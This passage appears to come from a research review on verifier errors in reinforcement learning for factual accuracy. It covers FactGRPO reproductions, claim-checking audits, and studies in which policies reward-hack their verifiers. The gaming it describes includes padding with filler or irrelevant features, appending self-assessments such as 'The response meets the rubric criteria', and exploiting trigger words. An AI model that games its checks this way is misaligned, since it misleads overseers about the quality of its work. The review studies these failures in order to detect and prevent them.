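The falling win rates in the original experiments by Xilun Chen and colleagues are still better evidence of a policy learning to pad than anything in this study.

### Why FactGRPO's gain did not return

Xilun Chen and colleagues reported that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer. In the first rerun by Amatya and colleagues, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The obvious explanation is that the rerun trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original number. It also updated only a small adapter instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain because of this limited training.

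That explanation is incomplete, because part of the original gain came before reinforcement learning. Supervised training alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on general instructions. The rerun used the same 3,000 released examples, but its supervised stage changed precision by only 0.2 points in each case. The untrained model also scored about ten points higher on biographies in the rerun than in the original, so the two groups were not measuring quite the same thing. They also used different numbers of biographies.

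Another outside run raises similar doubts. Luo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a version of the three-term reward. Its average precision stayed at about 63%, while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. On the hardest set of questions, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%, but precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The model wrote more supported claims and, on these questions, more unsupported ones too. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the additional claims were relevant.

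Two outside attempts with this Llama model have failed to reproduce the gain in precision, though neither followed the original setup faithfully. Tong Chen and colleagues found that a VeriScore reward cut unsupported claims in another model by about a third. The reward can evidently work, but its success seems to depend on details that nobody has yet isolated. A full-length rerun that counted filler after each stage would settle much of this.

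### How the measurement moves the scores

The methods that produced long answers differed by at most seven points in precision on biographies. Several scoring choices changed the results by more than that, or by enough to reverse a ranking.

Splitting also varies from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Much of this noise should cancel in an average over hundreds of answers. But in training, a policy learns from differences between a few answers to one question, and the noise could easily determine which answer scores highest.

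The evidence source matters far more. Checking biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model in the ranking to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

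That last result suggests that FactGRPO did not gain its supported claims mainly through off-topic padding. General facts about gardening or immigration law seldom appear in a person's own article, so this check would count few of them as supported, and a method that relied mainly on them should have done worse here relative to the others. This evidence is indirect, since the retrieval could also have missed relevant passages.

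Recall depends heavily on K. On the same biographies, the untrained model's F1 was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. VeriScore's median rule sets K from the pool of models being compared, so adding one verbose model changes every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues therefore fixed K, but no particular value is correct.

Scores on short answers also depend on the judge. Regrading TruthfulQA with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the labels and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large accuracy losses under both judges.

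### Three hundred claims checked by hand

To test the checker, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They took 50 claims from each of the six models and balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims, and between relevant and irrelevant ones. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the evidence supported a claim, so many cases were hard even for people who had the search results. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

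Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. The untrained model's average biography had 12.0 accepted claims and 15.6 rejected ones. As a rough correction, if 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones were really supported, the supported share would be about 62% instead of 43%. The true figure could be quite different, because the annotators agreed mostly on the clearer cases and had balanced the sample by label. But the correction is more than twice as large as any gap between the methods that write long answers.

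False rejections on this scale would also distort training. If the verifier reliably accepts platitudes but often rejects specific facts that the evidence supports, the padding rule favours platitudes even more than the policy's true error rates would imply.

The relevance filter was less reliable than the verifier. Among claims on which the annotators agreed, it was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed, even though the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision as upper bounds. If the same error rate holds for supported claims, the untrained model produced about 0.8 filler claims per biography rather than 1.4, and FactGRPO about 0.6 rather than 1.1.

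## False claims that the verifier accepts, 2024 to November 2026

Merging duplicate claims, weighting claims and penalizing every claim change how a reward counts the verifier's labels, but they don't make the labels more accurate. If a verifier accepts some kinds of false claim more often than others, a policy can raise its score by writing more of those kinds, without padding or hedging.

### How verifier errors change the score

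Let P be an answer's true precision, the share of its claims that a perfect verifier would accept. The false-rejection rate m is the share of true claims that the real verifier rejects, and the false-acceptance rate f is the share of false claims that it accepts. On average, measured precision is then

P(1 − m) + (1 − P)f.

The painter's original biography has six true claims and four false ones, so P is 0.6. With m at 0.2 and f at 0.1, measured precision averages 0.48 + 0.04, or 0.52. If the policy replaces the four false claims with four other false claims of a kind that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, measured precision rises to an average of 0.72, though the biography is no more accurate. To reach 0.72 by correcting errors instead, the policy would have to fix almost three of the four false claims, raising P to about 0.89.

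Rewriting the same formula as f + (1 − m − f)P makes the reward for accuracy easier to see. Correcting one claim out of ten adds 0.07 to measured precision when f is 0.1, but only 0.02 when f is 0.6. A policy that has learned to write false claims that the verifier easily accepts therefore gains much less by correcting them.

A test on ordinary text can miss this danger. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of one kind of false claim and 9% of all others, and the first kind makes up 2% of a model's false claims. The average false-acceptance rate is then about 10%, and a sample of 100 false claims would contain only about two of the easily accepted kind. If training shifts all the model's false claims to that kind, f rises to 60% although the verifier hasn't changed. Average accuracy on ordinary text therefore doesn't limit the damage that a verifier's errors can do in training. This also applies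 to the 300-claim audit by Amatya and colleagues, since none of the models they sampled had clearly learned to fool VeriScore.

### Phrases that raise a score without adding facts

Some checkers respond to wording unrelated to the facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They tested this phrase and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, scoring each by itself and also adding each to the end of real summaries.

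On four of the six metrics, a phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. The table gives one example for each of the four metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace picked examples with large effects, so the gains in the table are bigger than the averages.

| Metric | Subject of the summary | Original score | With phrase added | Phrase alone |
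|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | People in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| UniEval | Benefits of a text-encoding method | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| AlignScore | Release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

SummaC-Conv scored corrected summaries no higher than the originals, so under that metric a policy would gain more by adding the phrase than by correcting errors. Most of the metrics also gave a large bonus for padding an inaccurate summary with an irrelevant sentence copied from the source.

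The exception was a metric in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates the summary directly. Its scores hardly moved when the phrases were added, and it consistently scored corrected summaries higher. However, it sometimes relied on the model's own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on source documents altered to contain false statements. Each document came with two summaries, one that matched the altered text and one that was true but unsupported by it. The metric rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate.

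Stray phrases are probably a smaller threat to claim-based rewards, because these mostly use language models as verifiers and a splitter would often separate such a phrase from the claim before it. The verifier's reliance on prior knowledge could matter more. Xilun Chen's and Tong Chen's groups each used a verifier from the same model family as the policy. If both models learned the same misconception, the verifier may accept a false claim that the retrieved passages don't support.

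Empty wording can also fool language models. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that judge models sometimes accept non-word symbols or a generic opening to a line of reasoning as a correct answer. Rewording can mislead fact-checkers that search the web. In *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it lowered one system's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

### A weak verifier and a growing share of false credit

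Those tests used texts that researchers had deliberately altered. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether training produces such texts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, and a verifier decided whether each answer met each criterion in the question's rubric. One pair of runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another pair used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers, but its grades never counted toward the reward.

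Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak medical verifier, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

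Before training, the weak verifier had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria, judged against the panel's majority. That figure isn't directly comparable with 39% or 65%, which are shares of newly credited criteria only, but it gave little hint that most of the policy's later gains would be false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed that the answers had suffered. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, it was still rising at the end.

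Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a loose match of topic. The proportions barely changed during training, so the policy mostly produced more of the same kinds of mistakes rather than new ones. They were also nearly identical for the two verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

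The study is only indirectly about factual claims, because a rubric criterion usually tests whether an answer contains something, not whether a statement is true. But the reward has the same structure, in which a language model issues many small verdicts and a formula combines them. The mistakes also have counterparts in fact-checking. For example, a verifier that accepts a loose match of topic would credit the painter with the 1908 medal.

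### Answers that praise themselves

In another rubric experiment, the policy came close to writing Ramprasad and Wallace's assertion phrase by itself. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. In the baseline, the small model first imitated answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the paper's own method, the larger model corrected the small model's answers word by word. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

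As training on science questions continued, the baseline's answers increasingly included claims that they met the requirements. When prompted for a derivation in statistical physics, the baseline described one as though it had already presented it. Its answer also included a claim to be at least 7,000 words long and the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer full marks. The other model wrote out formulas for the derivation and received 0.648.

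After 600 steps, a search for such wording flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers and 1.7% of the other method's. Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an added instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness alone. The baseline's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The added instruction largely removed a weakness that had accounted for more than half of the baseline's score.

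The habit may have come partly from the example answers used in preparation, which the larger model wrote with access to the rubric. Reinforcement learning then made it much more common. In a claim-based pipeline, a statement like "this answer is accurate" would probably not receive much reward, because no search result would support it. A verifier that reads the whole answer, like the one that gave the 0-to-10 rating Tong Chen's policy exploited, seems more vulnerable to such statements.

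### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact one

Both rubric studies had to use other language models as the standard of truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the true quality of every answer. The task is to explain why an access-control policy, a set of rules for allowing or blocking an action, made a particular decision. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the action. A program works out which features determined the decision, and an explanation scores well if it cites those and few others.

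They trained a model with four billion parameters on this exact score, then repeated the training with faulty verifiers. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation can pass this check by citing nearly every feature, because adding an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Under this verifier, the training score reached 0.940 on new cases, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

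The table shows the true quality of the explanations after 150 training steps. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where a row has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | True quality afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards citing the right features, ignores wrong ones | 0.692 |
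| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 |

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, with 0.865 against an average of 0.871 for the exact score. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one run. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the program did the rest. A factuality verifier has the harder job of deciding whether evidence supports a claim.

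Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model family and several training settings. In all ten repeat runs, the model trained on the sufficiency check ended below its counterpart trained on the exact score, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. But the gaps were smaller than in the first set of runs, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the decrease.

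The sufficiency check resembles a factuality reward that counts supported claims without penalizing irrelevant ones, although citing features differs from stating facts about the world. The policy exploited the check as the padding rule would suggest. This exploit is weaker evidence about false claims that pass, because the check was correct about what it measured.

### Why random errors do less harm

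Some researchers argue that training can tolerate an unreliable verifier. The best-known figures come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, who trained models to write short Python programs. Unit tests supplied the correct reward. In the main experiment, the researchers reversed every test result for all answers to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With up to 20% of questions affected, Qwen3 8B finished within one percentage point of its score when trained on the correct reward, and with 30% within about two. The margins of error allow larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20%. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

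GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the results for a question turns each answer's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

When p is 0.2, the average push is 0.6A. This is weaker than before but still in the right direction, so over many questions, training still reinforces good answers. When p is 0.5, the average push is zero.

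Claim-level scoring has the same protection if the verifier's errors are random. If m and f are the same for every claim, however the policy words it, measured precision is f + (1 − m − f)P. As long as m + f is below 1, meaning the verifier accepts true claims more often than false ones, only a higher P raises the average score. The policy can still pad, but it can't raise its average score by replacing one false claim with another.

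A verifier's systematic errors depend on what the answer says, so the policy can change how often they occur. If the verifier accepts false claims about prizes more often than false claims about birthplaces, the false prize claims receive more reward on average, and training reinforces the ones that pass. Checking a claim again usually removes a random error, but a systematic error recurs and the false claim is rewarded each time.

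Plesner and colleagues redrew the verifier's errors each time a question came up, and they note that these experiments don't model lasting blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the policy's real score fell, although the judge still accepted over 90% of correct results. Each judge had only one run, but a policy exploiting false acceptances would produce this pattern.

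Random errors are not always mild, either. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864 if the reversals applied to single answers, 0.854 if they applied to single tests, and 0.891 if they applied to whole questions. In the access-control task, 15% random errors did about as much damage as the sufficiency check. One reason is that the errors occurred separately in each of the ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one error. A factuality verifier also makes mistakes claim by claim, so the results for whole questions are the least relevant to it.

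### The kind of error matters more than the rate

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed the improvement but hardly affected the final accuracy.

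Systematic false rejections also mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one confused the language detector by repeating English words. Such workarounds are easier in arithmetic because a model can always write the same number in another way. If a verifier rejects every claim about a painter whose life is recorded only in a parish archive, rewording the claims won't help. Egashira and colleagues note that a model can't learn anything useful about a subject if the verifier rejects every claim about it.

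Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right number, it accepted almost every answer by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but did not reach its full ability. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, as the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of working through the problem.

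The difference between the two words depends on what else changes when the model uses them. Egashira and colleagues measured whether the answers that already contained a given phrase before training were more or less accurate than the model's other answers. Common phrases led to collapse if they were associated with less accurate answers, and to a plateau if they were associated with more accurate ones. Rare phrases associated with less accurate answers tended to disappear, because correct answers without them received just as much reward.

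For a factuality reward, this suggests asking what kind of writing a verifier's mistakes encourage. Suppose a verifier accepts too many false claims that contain exact dates. This may only slow the policy's progress if most of the dates it gives are correct, but if most are made up, rewarding dates would train it to make up more. No one has yet run this test on biographies.

A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted numbers near the right one and changed it to accept wrong numbers on only one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the final results were worse, especially for the larger model. They attribute this to one-sided errors pushing every answer in the same direction, whereas errors on both sides roughly cancel.

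Li, Pandey and Chen add another factor, the number of questions that share the same mistake. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The verifier had the same number of errors in both cases.

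Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%. When one wrong answer passed on all 64, the average was 16%, with very different results from run to run. At a higher learning rate, the share ended 60 percentage points above its starting level. This happens because all the problems share the same parameters. If a wrong answer earns reward on one problem and fails on the other 63, training makes it less likely 63 times and more likely only once, whereas an answer that passes on every problem is always reinforced. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

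They offer this as a possible reason why some studies find verifier errors harmless and others disastrous, but they haven't tested it on a large model. In biographies, it would mean that a verifier's error about one painter's medal matters little. Accepting "was among those honoured" whenever a page mentions a prize could matter a great deal, because the policy can use the phrase about anyone.

Similar behaviour appears in much larger models. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given examples correctly. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, did not use this shortcut.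 The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but can't establish that the training caused the shortcut.

### A better verifier

Switching to a stronger verifier is the most direct remedy, and it helped in every comparison. False credit stayed roughly level with Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier. Plesner and colleagues' larger judge fell only about three points short of real tests, while the smaller one fell about twenty points short. A stronger verifier costs more money because the training run calls it for every answer, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is partly why weak verifiers remain common.

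Even with the strong verifier, at least 15% of the newly credited criteria were credited wrongly. The strong verifier also could not fix a reward that measured the wrong thing. Strong judges preferred the trained model's medical and science answers when they graded with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers and rated the trained model's lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. A perfect claim verifier would have the same limitation if the reward favored padding.

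When a developer can fix only some of a verifier's mistakes, the choice of which to fix can affect the trained model's accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed the same wrong answer, which the verifier had accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap averaged 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so nobody watching only the training score would have noticed the difference in accuracy.

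### A second opinion during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that monitoring the training run more closely cannot, in general, reveal whether the verifier accepts false claims. The verifier could give the same labels whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is false. The policy would then receive the same rewards and learn the same things in both cases, so the complete training record would be identical, and no program that reads only this record could distinguish them. Detecting false acceptances requires a source of information about correctness other than the verifier.

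One such source is a second verifier that grades the answers but never supplies the reward, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found the false credit. This verifier need not be a bigger model if its task is stricter. For their final comparison, Wang, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier in the other study, but required it to quote the passage in the answer that met each criterion. A program then checked that the answer contained the quotation. A claim verifier could likewise quote the sentence in its evidence that supports the claim, and a program could check the quotation. This would stop the verifier from accepting a claim on its own knowledge alone, though it could still misread a genuine quotation.

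The second verifier only helps where its mistakes differ from the first one's. If both accept the same false claims, both scores rise and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' two verifiers failed in almost the same proportions across the different kinds of mistake, so two language models may well make the same mistakes.

They also propose a warning sign that needs no second verifier. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in view, and a program computes how much less likely those answers would be without it. This gap should narrow as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the indicator tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee but still allows a useful indicator. The method would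 need adapting for open factual questions, which have no rubric to show the policy.

### Auditing before and during training

A developer can also look for exploitable verifier errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this for code and tool use by feeding a verifier many unusual inputs to find incorrect ones that it accepts. One such error is treating printed output as proof that a program works.

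Arunkumar and colleagues measure verifier errors by writing explanations of known quality, some precise, some padded and some wrong, and giving them to the verifier in pairs. The selection error s is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency check and 0.504, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision. They also record whether the verifier scores explanations too high or too low on average.

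In their first set of runs, these measurements tracked the damage closely:

damage ≈ β · s · u.

Damage is the true quality lost compared with training on the exact score, and u is the share of training steps in which the sampled answers received different rewards. The factor β was 1.81 for verifiers whose scores were too high and 0.77 for those whose scores were too low. The formula came after those runs, so it did not predict their results. In the second implementation, the factors were 0.565 and 0.175, so over-generous verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error. But developers can't yet use an audit of this kind to predict how much quality they will lose.

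The same audit would be easy to adapt to factuality. The quality of the six versions of the painter's biography is already known, and F1@20 scores the version with ten platitudes higher than the one with two errors corrected. A fuller set would include false claims in many wordings, since the audit can find only the weaknesses it tests for. It would also have to compare answers to the same question, as GRPO does.

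Audits during training can catch errors that the first audit missed. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the rest wrong, and the model had been given examples of copying such hints. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

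They then audited some or all of the accepted answers, revealing their true labels, and added a correction to each update. The correction makes the audited wrong answers less likely, but leaves out any part of that change that would slow the rise in the verifier's reward. Test accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of switching to the correct verifier for some training steps. Using it every tenth step undid most of a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept the rewarded wording and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the correct one still provided a training signal.

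In these small tasks, a program supplies the true labels for free. For long factual answers, the labels usually come from people with access to the evidence. At four dollars an answer, auditing a quarter of the roughly 16,000 answers in Xilun Chen's training run would cost about $16,000. The labels would also be less certain than those for arithmetic, since Amatya and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the claims.
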